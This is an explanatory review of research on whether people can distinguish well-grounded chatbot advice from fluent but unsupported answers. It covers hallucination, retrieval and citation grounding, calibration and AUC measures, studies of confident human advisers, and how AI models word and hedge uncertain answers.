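# Whether users can tell grounded AI advice from fluent guesswork, and whether they prefer expressed uncertainty

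## What grounded advice is and how judgement of it is measured

Chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate text in reply to questions) now answer medical, legal and financial questions from the public. Their answers are usually fluent and confident, but some are wrong. Researchers study whether users can tell well-founded advice from unfounded advice, and whether they want the chatbot to indicate when an answer may be wrong.

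Suppose a woman who is ten weeks pregnant and has had high blood pressure for years asks whether aspirin would lower her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. One system replies, "Yes, aspirin can help. Doctors often recommend it to women who had high blood pressure before pregnancy, because it lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia. The usual dose is 81 mg a day, and your obstetrician can confirm that it suits you." Another replies, "Yes, a daily aspirin makes sense in your situation. High blood pressure raises the risk of pre-eclampsia, and aspirin brings that risk down. Most women take one standard 325 mg tablet a day, but check with your obstetrician first." American clinical guidelines support the 81 mg dose for this purpose, not the 325 mg dose. The grammar, tone and layout of the replies don't show which dose is right, and both replies mention checking with an obstetrician,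 so a reader who doesn't already know the dose has to look it up to find the error.

Right and wrong answers from real models often look much the same. *From Small to Large* (2026) prints the explanations that a smaller and a larger model from one provider gave for the same medical exam question. The explanations match in length, form and confidence, but differ on a single anatomical fact that decides the answer. The paper describes this as typical of wrong answers from the models it covers.

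Advice is grounded when evidence, sources or reasoning support it in the user's own case. The 81 mg dose has good support for the woman above but none for a neighbour who is allergic to aspirin. Fluency is how smooth, well organised and easy to read a text is, whether or not it is true. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) explicitly tells its AI judge that a factually wrong sentence can still be fluent.

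### Why fluency comes with or without support

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and the software picks one and adds it. Developers shape those probabilities first through pretraining, which fits the model to a huge body of text, and then through post-training, which adjusts its behaviour, often with human ratings or graded tasks.

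In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why this process gets form right more reliably than fact. A model learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, whereas a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. They show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The sentences with wrong dates will be as well formed as those with correct ones. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

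Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, or decline to answer, when it lacks a sound basis. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) trained models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, which had ChatGPT's fluent, confident, well-structured style but were less factually accurate than ChatGPT's own answers.

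A model can hold some information about its own reliability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that three models' internal probabilities, which they call model confidence, separated right answers from wrong ones well above chance. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes close to denying this when it describes generative systems as lacking any internal machinery for verification, so that plausible wording takes the place of evaluation. Chat interfaces do not normally display model confidence, so readers must judge an answer's reliability from the prose alone.

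### What retrieval and citations add

Many systems now look things up before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In the common set-up, which *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes for medicine, developers cut trusted documents into short passages and convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, the software finds the passages that match it best and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. This can improve answers, but it doesn't eliminate hallucinations.

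Systems differ in how much the passages constrain the answer. *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of grounding. In best-effort grounding, the evidence informs the text but need not support each claim. In soft grounding, training or revision discourages unsupported claims. In hard grounding, the system must support its claims or withhold them. Hard grounding is the easiest to audit, but it can leave more questions unanswered, for instance when the search misses the relevant passage.

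Citations let the reader check a claim, in theory. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) ask whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. An ordinary list of links often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes not even that. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited whether sources supported the claims in three models' answers to biomedical research questions. For the best model, DeepSeek-V4, the cited paper supported the claim in only 41% of the citations that led to a real source. The judges were AI models that read titles and abstracts, so they will have missed some support deeper in the papers.

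Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave fourteen models sections from four clinical guidelines and 222 synthetic questions, and told the models to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37%. The best model on this measure reached 78%. In one failure, an answer about aspirin in pregnancy gave the 81 mg dose and said treatment should start from 12 weeks, but the quotation covered only the dose and purpose, not the timing.

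In most of these shortfalls, support existed but the answer didn't show it. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge search the guideline sections Opus 5 had read, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85%. So an answer can be better grounded than its citations suggest. Some answers are worse grounded than their citations suggest, and a reader who takes the presence of a quotation as proof will miss both problems.

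To judge whether a passage P supports a statement s, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, ask whether an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, object that a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish between quotation, paraphrase and inference, which all count as support but deserve different amounts of scrutiny. In the pregnant woman's case, the guideline states the dose outright, but the chatbot has to infer from her medical history that the advice suits her. If it has read only two lines about her, it is most likely to make a mistake in that inference.

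Support from a document is also different from truth. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital from memory, when the documents it was given do not contain the fact. A checker that compares answers only with the documents will flag this one as unsupported. An answer that faithfully follows an outdated guideline will pass the same check and still be wrong.

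### Correctness as a stand-in

Checking whether each claim is supported is slow and often needs an expert, so studies of readers seldom measure grounding directly. Most use questions with known answers and test whether people can tell right responses from wrong ones.

That shortcut is sensible but imperfect. Blind guessing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time, and better models also reach right answers for bad reasons. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), which tests open models on the Spanish exam for medical residents, finds that a correct choice frequently rests on rejecting another option for a wrong reason. In one case, the reason contradicts the textbook fact that pulmonary fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbed fingers. The reported rate of such errors is too high, because the automated judge sometimes misread negatively worded options. *Right Answer, Wrong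 Reason* (2026) similarly finds that correct clinical answers scored lower than incorrect ones, 0.21 against 0.40, on its measure of faithfulness (whether the stated reasoning reflects how the model got to its answer). The paper attributes this to models reaching some right answers by shortcuts and then supplying plausible clinical language.

A reader who doubts a guess that happens to be right has judged its basis correctly, but an experiment that scores readers on whether the answer was right will count that doubt as a mistake. Such experiments measure judgement of grounding only indirectly, though their results are still the best evidence available on most of this subject.

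### Authorship, correctness, trust and reliance

Studies of how people judge AI text measure at least four different things, often under similar names.

Some ask whether readers can tell that a machine wrote the text, which has little to do with the quality of the advice. The pregnant woman in the aspirin example could tell that a chatbot wrote both replies and still not know which dose to take.

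Other studies ask users how likely they think the system's answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues call this probability "human confidence", which means the same as "user confidence". With enough of these ratings, researchers can work out whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

Trust is an attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. It can be high or low for reasons unrelated to the answer the user is given. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, warns that a trust score alone cannot establish good judgement, which depends on whether trust changes with evidence about the system's performance.

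Reliance is behaviour: acting on the answer, or adopting it as one's own. It can part company with trust, since somebody with no doctor within reach may follow a chatbot they do not much believe. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the level of reliance as

$$\gamma = \Pr\left[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\right]$$

where $a$ is the person's final decision, $y^{AI}$ is the system's recommendation and $y^{H}$ is what the person would have chosen unaided. The condition after the bar restricts the measure to disagreements. A woman who already knew the 81 mg dose and then reads it in a chatbot's reply has agreed with the system, but nobody can say that she relied on it. This is why many experiments record a decision before the advice and another after it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*,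 reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used a procedure of this kind.

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues think this definition confuses two faults. A person may follow the system too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions. Telling people the system's average accuracy might correct the first fault, but it doesn't help them pick out the bad cases. The definition can also be unfair to users. If the system is right nine times in ten on some kind of question and the user only four times in ten, following the system is the better bet every time, but the definition still counts it as over-reliance when the system turns out to be wrong.

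### Calibration and discrimination

The same split between overall level and case-by-case judgement runs through the measurement of confidence. Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues measure it by expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\right|$$

To compute the error, one sorts all $N$ ratings into $M$ bins of equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and finds the absolute gap in each bin $B_m$ between the average confidence and the share of answers that were correct. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of ratings in each bin. It is zero when average confidence matches accuracy in every bin. Because the gaps are absolute, the error does not by itself distinguish people who are too sure from people who are not sure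 enough.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC), and it has a simple reading: pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUC is the chance that the right one received the higher rating. With ties counted as half,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_{+}} \sum_{j=1}^{N_{-}} \left[ I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2} I(C_i = C_j) \right]$$

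where $N_{+}$ and $N_{-}$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the ratings given to a right and a wrong answer, and $I$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value below 0.5 would mean, as *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) notes, that plausibility actively misleads the judge. Readers of ordinary chatbot explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues came out at about 0.6.

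Suppose a system gives ten answers, six of them right, and a user rates each one as 90% likely to be right. All ten ratings fall in one bin, where average confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.6, so the calibration error is 0.3. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Each pair is tied and counts as half a point, so the AUC is 12/24 = 0.5. If the user then reads a warning that chatbots make mistakes and lowers every rating to 60%, the calibration error falls to zero, but the AUC stays at 0.5 because every pair is still tied.

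| Ratings for the ten answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.5 |
| 70% for the six right, 50% for the four wrong | 0.38 | 1.0 |

The user in the last row sorts the answers perfectly but has the largest calibration error of the three, because they rate the right answers at 70% instead of 100% and the wrong answers at 50% instead of 0%.

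Calibration error also depends heavily on which questions the researcher chooses. The user who says 90% every time would have zero calibration error on a set of questions where the system got nine out of ten right. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions across a range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Part of the overconfidence in such an experiment may therefore reflect how hard the questions were.

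*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) applies the point to the AI systems themselves. If a model adds the same hedge (such as "I'm not sure, but") to every answer, the doubt it expresses may match its overall error rate, but the reader can't use the hedge to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. General caution still has some value. A woman who thinks her chatbot is right 60% of the time is more likely to call her obstetrician than one who thinks it is right 90% of the time. But if she has ten answers and time to check only four, general caution doesn't help her choose which four.

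## Why people take confidence as a sign of knowledge: research on human advisers

People had to judge advice they could not check long before chatbots existed. Psychologists have studied how they do it, using fictional financial advisers, accident witnesses, sports forecasts and doctors. Many of the experiments separately vary how sure an adviser sounds and how often the adviser is right, to see whether people respond to confidence or accuracy.

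### Two shortcuts

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. People tend to think a statement more likely to be true when it is easy to process, for instance because the type is clear, the words are simple or they have seen the statement before. The usual explanation is that they notice the ease but not its cause, and take it as a sign that the statement fits what they already know. This works reasonably well when familiar claims are mostly true, but fails when the text is easy for a reason unrelated to truth, such as good editing.

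The confidence heuristic is the rule of thumb that someone who sounds sure probably knows. It can give a different result from the shortcut of trusting text that reads well. "Take 325 mg, definately" sounds sure despite the misspelling, while "I'm not certain, but I believe the usual dose is 81 mg" reads well but sounds unsure. A typical chatbot answer both reads well and sounds sure, so either shortcut would lead a reader to believe it.

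Price and Stone (2004) named the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. They showed college students two fictional financial advisers' estimates of how likely each stock in a series was to rise. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), both advisers predicted the same direction for every stock and were right on 18 out of 24. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other added 15 percentage points of confidence, saying 80%, for example, when the first said 65%.

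Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). They also thought this adviser knew more. In the third experiment, Price and Stone found that confidence affected how many correct calls the students believed each adviser had made.

The students' preference for the overconfident adviser has some basis. Suppose the moderate adviser says 75% every time, which matches 18 correct calls out of 24, and the other says 90%. The overconfident adviser's number is closer to the outcome on all 18 correct calls and further away on only six. The moderate adviser does slightly better on mean squared error, a common score for probability forecasts that penalizes large misses heavily (0.19 against 0.21, where lower is better). But a student who went through the list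 stock by stock could reasonably conclude that the overconfident adviser had done better. Price and Stone suggest that students may have liked the extreme forecasts because they were easier to tell apart, which would explain the preference but not the miscounting.

Relying on confidence can also be sensible. Sah and colleagues note that when experimenters let advisers express their real confidence, it often correlated with accuracy, though the link can be weak. Relying on confidence becomes a problem when an adviser can sound sure without consequences.

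### When the confident adviser turns out to be wrong

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) studied how mistakes affect a witness's credibility. In one experiment, summarised by the British Psychological Society, participants at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

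Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, argue that people presume confidence is a valid sign of being right when they have nothing else to go on. Once they see how well someone's confidence matches their accuracy, they judge the person by that match, so an error counts less against a witness who was unsure about it.

In their first test of this, Sah and colleagues asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Better guesses improved their chances of winning a $100 prize. After each guess, they received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser gave a ten-pound range and a level of confidence, which averaged 95% for some advisers and 30% for others. Each participant had a single adviser, who was either right about all of the first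 five photographs or wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight after each of those five photographs.

Accuracy mattered most for credibility. Confident advisers earned somewhat higher ratings than unconfident ones when both were accurate (4.00 against 3.67), but lower ratings when both were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84).

Sah and colleagues also measured reliance, using a quantity that researchers call the weight of advice:

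$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{adviser's estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has given the advice a weight of 15/20, or 0.75. On average, people gave accurate advisers a weight of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54. The advisers' confidence made no significant difference, so when feedback was clear and free, people mostly judged advisers by their accuracy.

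The second study, with 377 people, varied the feedback. Some participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, and some never did. The rest could buy the information for one lottery ticket, when they could win at most two on a photograph. The table gives the average weight of advice.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
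| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant, but the other two differences are. Without feedback, people gave accurate and inaccurate advisers nearly the same weight (0.77 and 0.79). They rated a confident, accurate adviser they couldn't check at 3.54 for credibility, against 4.41 from people who had seen proof of the adviser's accuracy, yet they followed the advice just as closely as those people did.

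The third group is the most relevant to someone who could check a chatbot's answer but would have to spend time or money to do so. In this group, 35% of people with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. The adviser's accuracy did not affect whether people bought feedback. Among people who never bought it, the adviser's confidence roughly doubled the weight they gave the advice, from 0.42 to 0.83. Confidence made no difference among buyers, but buyers may differ from non-buyers in other ways.

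Feedback does not always correct the first impression. Price and Stone's students saw how the stocks turned out and still preferred the overconfident adviser, perhaps because the discrepancy was small enough to miss. An adviser who claims 90% confidence and gets 18 of 24 predictions right is only three or four short. Five straight misses at a claimed 95% would be easier to notice, since they would happen about once in three million tries if the claims were accurate.

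Noisy outcomes and optimism also make it harder to judge an adviser's accuracy. In *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* (Leong and Zaki, 2017), people watched advisers predict a stock's performance, some better than chance and some worse. Despite repeated feedback, they overestimated the advisers' accuracy and bet on the predictions more than the record justified. Reasons to doubt an adviser may have even less effect than a visible record. A legal commentary on JD Supra describes a 2022 study of eyewitness testimony in which the witness's certainty affected credibility more than any other factor, even when there were reasons to doubt the testimony's accuracy.

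### Uncertain advisers and uncertain advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguish advisers who are unsure of themselves from advisers who state confidently that the outcome is uncertain. They think it confuses the two to conclude from the experiments above that people dislike uncertainty. In eleven studies with 4,806 participants, they varied the two separately. In most of the studies, people predicted sports results with the help of advice based on betting markets, then rated the advice or chose between advisers.

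Advisers lost credibility when they opened a baseball prediction with "I am not sure, but", but not when they gave the Chicago Cubs a 57% chance of winning. Participants rated the 57% forecast more highly than a flat statement that the Cubs would win. They also accepted ranges and the phrase "more likely to win". Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) notes that "probably" was an exception, lowering ratings even when the adviser otherwise sounded confident.

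When people chose between an adviser who made a flat prediction and one who gave an approximate chance, more than four in five preferred the approximate chance, whichever order the advisers came in. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice*, a 2022 economics blog post on the research, quotes figures showing that 82.4% chose the second adviser when that adviser gave the approximate chance, and 16.2% did when that adviser gave the flat prediction.

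Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, later measured reliance on advice in twelve studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom received a statistical model's forecast. Everyone saw a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game, and at least half also saw a range around it, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In the studies where people chose game by game between their own forecast and the advice, the range made them about 3 percentage points more likely to take the advice.

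That is a small effect, but it goes against the idea that advisers must hide uncertainty to be listened to. The effect didn't depend on the quality of the advice, and in one of the studies the researchers gave some participants numbers they had deliberately made worse by random amounts. A range can therefore make a forecast look careful even when it isn't.

Sport is a favourable setting for uncertain advice, because every fan knows that nobody can be sure who will win. But somebody knows the right dose of a drug, so doubt about it suggests a gap in the adviser's knowledge. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people on this second kind of uncertainty, about facts that are knowable in principle.

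In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read instead that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the verbal statement reduced trust in the number significantly. It also slightly reduced trust in the report's writers, while the range did not.

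In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the 5% range around the unemployment figure, and changed "somewhat" higher or lower to "slightly" or "a lot". None of these changes significantly affected how uncertain people thought the number was, and the verbal version seemed more uncertain at every size. This suggests that the words didn't raise more doubt simply because "somewhat" could mean an error larger than 5%. Readers noticed whether the text mentioned uncertainty, and in what form, more than they noticed how much there was. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes readers will use expressed doubt to sort better answers from worse ones.

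Pooling their first four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that verbal uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, while a numerical range lowered it by 0.15. The mildest wording, calling a figure "estimated", did not make people regard it as any less certain. The team also ran a trial on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain than readers who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted it about as much.

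How people judge a confident adviser also depends on how they think. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This effect disappeared when the situation seemed to allow certainty, which fits the contrast between ball games and drug doses. The finding about reflective thinkers is harder to reconcile with Price and Stone, whose students were more drawn to the overconfident adviser if they scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking. The results may differ because enjoying thinking and stopping to question a first impression are separate traits.

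Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers could seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if their average confidence fell. People apparently take variation as evidence that the adviser can tell easy questions from hard ones.

### Doctors who voice uncertainty

Medical advice is closer to what people ask chatbots, but there is less evidence about it. The review *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* (2021) reports a study in which actors posing as patients told doctors they were worried about "something serious". The doctors' least common response was "I don't know". The review also covers patients whose cancer was diagnosed late, many of whom had first been given a harmless cause for their symptoms, with no mention of the alternatives.

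*How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty* (2024) reports that doctors disagree about how admitting uncertainty affects patients. Some thought that openness builds trust, while others feared that patients would doubt their competence. One doctor justified not mentioning that a scan might have missed something by saying that the patient needed a confident doctor.

Patients also disagree about how a doctor's uncertainty comes across. *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (2025) showed people videos of consultations in which the doctor expressed different levels of uncertainty. One participant said that words like "likely" and "unlikely" made the doctor seem more honest. A few thought that expressing uncertainty suggested a lack of confidence, including one who objected to the doctor's offer of a further test on a second visit.

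The effect of expressed uncertainty on satisfaction can depend on who is speaking. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (2022), a systematic review, describes Swiss research in which 120 people rated written scenarios and researchers also analyzed recordings of 36 family doctors with 69 of their patients. Expressed uncertainty was associated with lower satisfaction only when the doctor was a woman and the patient a man. The finding needs replication because the research included so few real consultations. The researchers also counted "I don't know" together with "maybe", "there's a good chance that" and "if you feel better in a week". Gaertig and Simmons found that people react quite differently to some of these forms, so a combined measure could easily hide both positive and negative effects.

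The grammar of a claim may also affect how credible it seems. The title of a 2024 paper in *Cognition* states its result: *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"*. Similarly, in the sports studies, "there is a 57% chance" earned better ratings than a flat prediction, while "I am 57% confident" earned about the same. Doctors can often attribute uncertainty to the illness rather than to themselves, for example by saying that most headaches of this kind pass but a few have a serious cause.

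*In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* (2025) reports that people with advanced illnesses prefer realistic and honest information about their prognosis, but that there is relatively little research on disclosing diagnostic uncertainty. Patients may react differently to an uncertain diagnosis than to an uncertain prognosis, because they know the future is uncertain but can take doubt about a diagnosis as the doctor's own shortcoming.

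### Predictions for AI advice

If people treat a chatbot as they treat a human adviser, they would probably prefer its confident answers as long as its errors stay hidden. They would follow wrong answers about as readily as right ones, and would check the confident ones least. Where feedback is quick and clear, confident errors would probably damage the chatbot's credibility more than hedged errors. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code and sees it crash gets this kind of feedback, much like a participant in the photograph study who learns the true weight.

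The effect of expressed uncertainty on trust should depend on its form. Advisers should lose little trust when they give a probability or range for an outcome nobody can know, such as how a court will rule, but more when they say "I'm not sure, but" before giving a drug dose. Experiments that add hedges to AI answers test this directly.

Medicine, law and finance rarely provide feedback that would expose a confident error. In medicine, one patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Suppose, for illustration, that the right dose of aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia from 20% to 16%. Of 100 women who take it, 80 would have been fine anyway, 16 fall ill despite good advice, and four benefit without knowing it. A woman who took the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice and stayed well would probably conclude that the advice had been right.

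Legal advice may go untested for years. A faulty clause in a contract does no harm until the parties disagree, and someone whose will is invalid never finds out. A dispute may settle before a court rules on the point. A client who loses also can't easily tell whether the advice was bad or the case was weak.

In finance, people do see the results of advice, but those results depend heavily on luck. Telling an adviser who is right 55% of the time from one who is guessing takes several hundred predictions, and few people make that many investment decisions in a lifetime. It may take thirty years to find out whether advice about a pension was good. Checking sooner usually means paying a professional, and in the experiment that charged for feedback, people bought it about a fifth of the time.

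## Whether an AI system's wording tracks how likely it is to be right

People who can't check an answer, and won't soon find out whether it was right, can judge it by little except its wording. A hedge such as "probably" helps them only if chatbots hedge more often when they are wrong. Researchers can test this without human readers by asking a model questions with known answers, grading its replies, and comparing the wording of the right and wrong ones.

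### How models word their wrong answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, ran such a test on five models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. They drew 142 factual questions from public tests of general knowledge, clinical medicine, law and common misconceptions, and asked each one both in full and with its subject left out. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A careful assistant would ask which chief. The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer 33.7% of the incomplete questions, and answered the rest.

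The models had no instructions to say how sure they were. Two raters divided the answers between them and sorted the wording into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally", or a plain statement) and assertive ("definitely"). The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of wrong answers against 11.1% of right ones), but they still left 75.3% of wrong answers unhedged. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, so a hedge is a useful warning. Its absence is little reassurance, though, because unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time.

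The wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56. In about 70% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, both answers have a hedge or neither does, so the wording doesn't separate them. Only the wrong answer has a hedge in about 22% of pairs, and only the right answer in about 8%. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of roughly 0.57, close to the 0.56 from the full three-level scale. The models gave about 1,170 answers, of which about 200 had a hedge. A user who threw out the hedged answers would lose about 70 right answers and keep about 390 wrong ones.

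Leaving out part of the question raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the wording of the answers hardly changed. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption about it. People who ask for advice often leave things out. Someone who asks a chatbot how much aspirin to take, without saying why, may get a dose for the wrong purpose in the same tone as any other answer.

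The experiment's design may make the models look worse than they are in ordinary use. Sadi and colleagues told them to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and ran the reasoning models (which can work through a problem before answering) at their lowest setting. Some answers in the "qualified" group contained weak hedges such as "likely". The experiment also included no proprietary models. Results varied considerably between models, with no hedge in 80.9% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 60.8% of those from its successor, Gemma 4.

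### Turning hedges into numbers

To measure calibration, researchers need to know what probability a hedge conveys. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four models write sentences that gave the same answer with different degrees of confidence. They paid online workers to score how confident 10,000 of the sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, and trained a small program to predict the scores. They then used the program to rate the wording of other models' answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard, short factual questions. The table shows the AUC for some of these models when they simply answered and when the researchers told them to hedge if unsure.

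| Model | AUC by default | AUC when told to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |

These figures count an abstention as zero confidence, so a model can score well by saying "I don't know" at the right times as well as by hedging. The jump for Claude Sonnet 4 suggests it had information about its own reliability that its default wording didn't convey. GPT-5 barely improved, so an instruction to hedge doesn't work for every model.

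Readers also disagree about how much confidence a phrase expresses, which the scores don't show. Tao and colleagues note that one person could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence and another 70%. To get a clean scale, they discarded scores far from the average, keeping only 12,762 of 50,000. A hedge that is well calibrated for the average reader may therefore mislead many individuals.

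*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison by some of the same researchers, gave 80 models a difficult multiple-choice exam and asked for both a hedged answer and a numerical confidence score. Another model judged how much doubt the hedges conveyed. The hedges were better calibrated than the numerical scores and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They also outperformed the probabilities the models had assigned to the words of their answers. More accurate models were not always better calibrated. GPT-4.1, for example, was accurate but poorly calibrated. Models' assessments of their own reliability were also better in subjects such as maths and biology than in law and history, which is a concern for people who want legal advice.

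Some of the small models' good results may be illusory. These models often failed to follow the instructions, and the judging model tended to rate garbled answers as uncertain. Since garbled answers were usually wrong, this made the small models look better at flagging their errors.

### Whether models use risk words consistently

A model might hedge badly because it uses words like "likely" inconsistently. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this separately from the models' knowledge by giving nine models lists of 100 simulated predictions, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12 for the chance of a flood. The models picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

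GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, always chose the same phrases when given the same numbers. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood on a measure that rises when a model uses stronger words for higher numbers and falls when it leaves phrases unused. Its choices were within 8 percentage points, on average, of the values experts attach to the phrases. Most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate how likely the event was.

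On certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models nearly always chose a middling phrase such as "somewhat certain", however spread out the predictions in a list were. But even the most spread-out lists were fairly tight. For an event with a chance of about 50%, the standard deviation ranged only from about 1.6 to 7 percentage points. One could reasonably describe all the lists in similar words, which makes the low scores less damning. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues ranked the lists by their variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

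The researchers supplied the numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how models describe their own answers. But GPT-5.4's result on likelihood suggests that a strong model has less trouble finding the right words than getting a good estimate of its own reliability into the answer.

### Training models to hedge when they are unsure

One way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times. If the answers all mean the same thing, the model seems sure, and if they scatter, it is probably guessing. Researchers group the answers by meaning and compute the semantic entropy:

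$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Ten answers that agree give an entropy of 0, while an even split between two doses gives about 0.69 (using natural logarithms).

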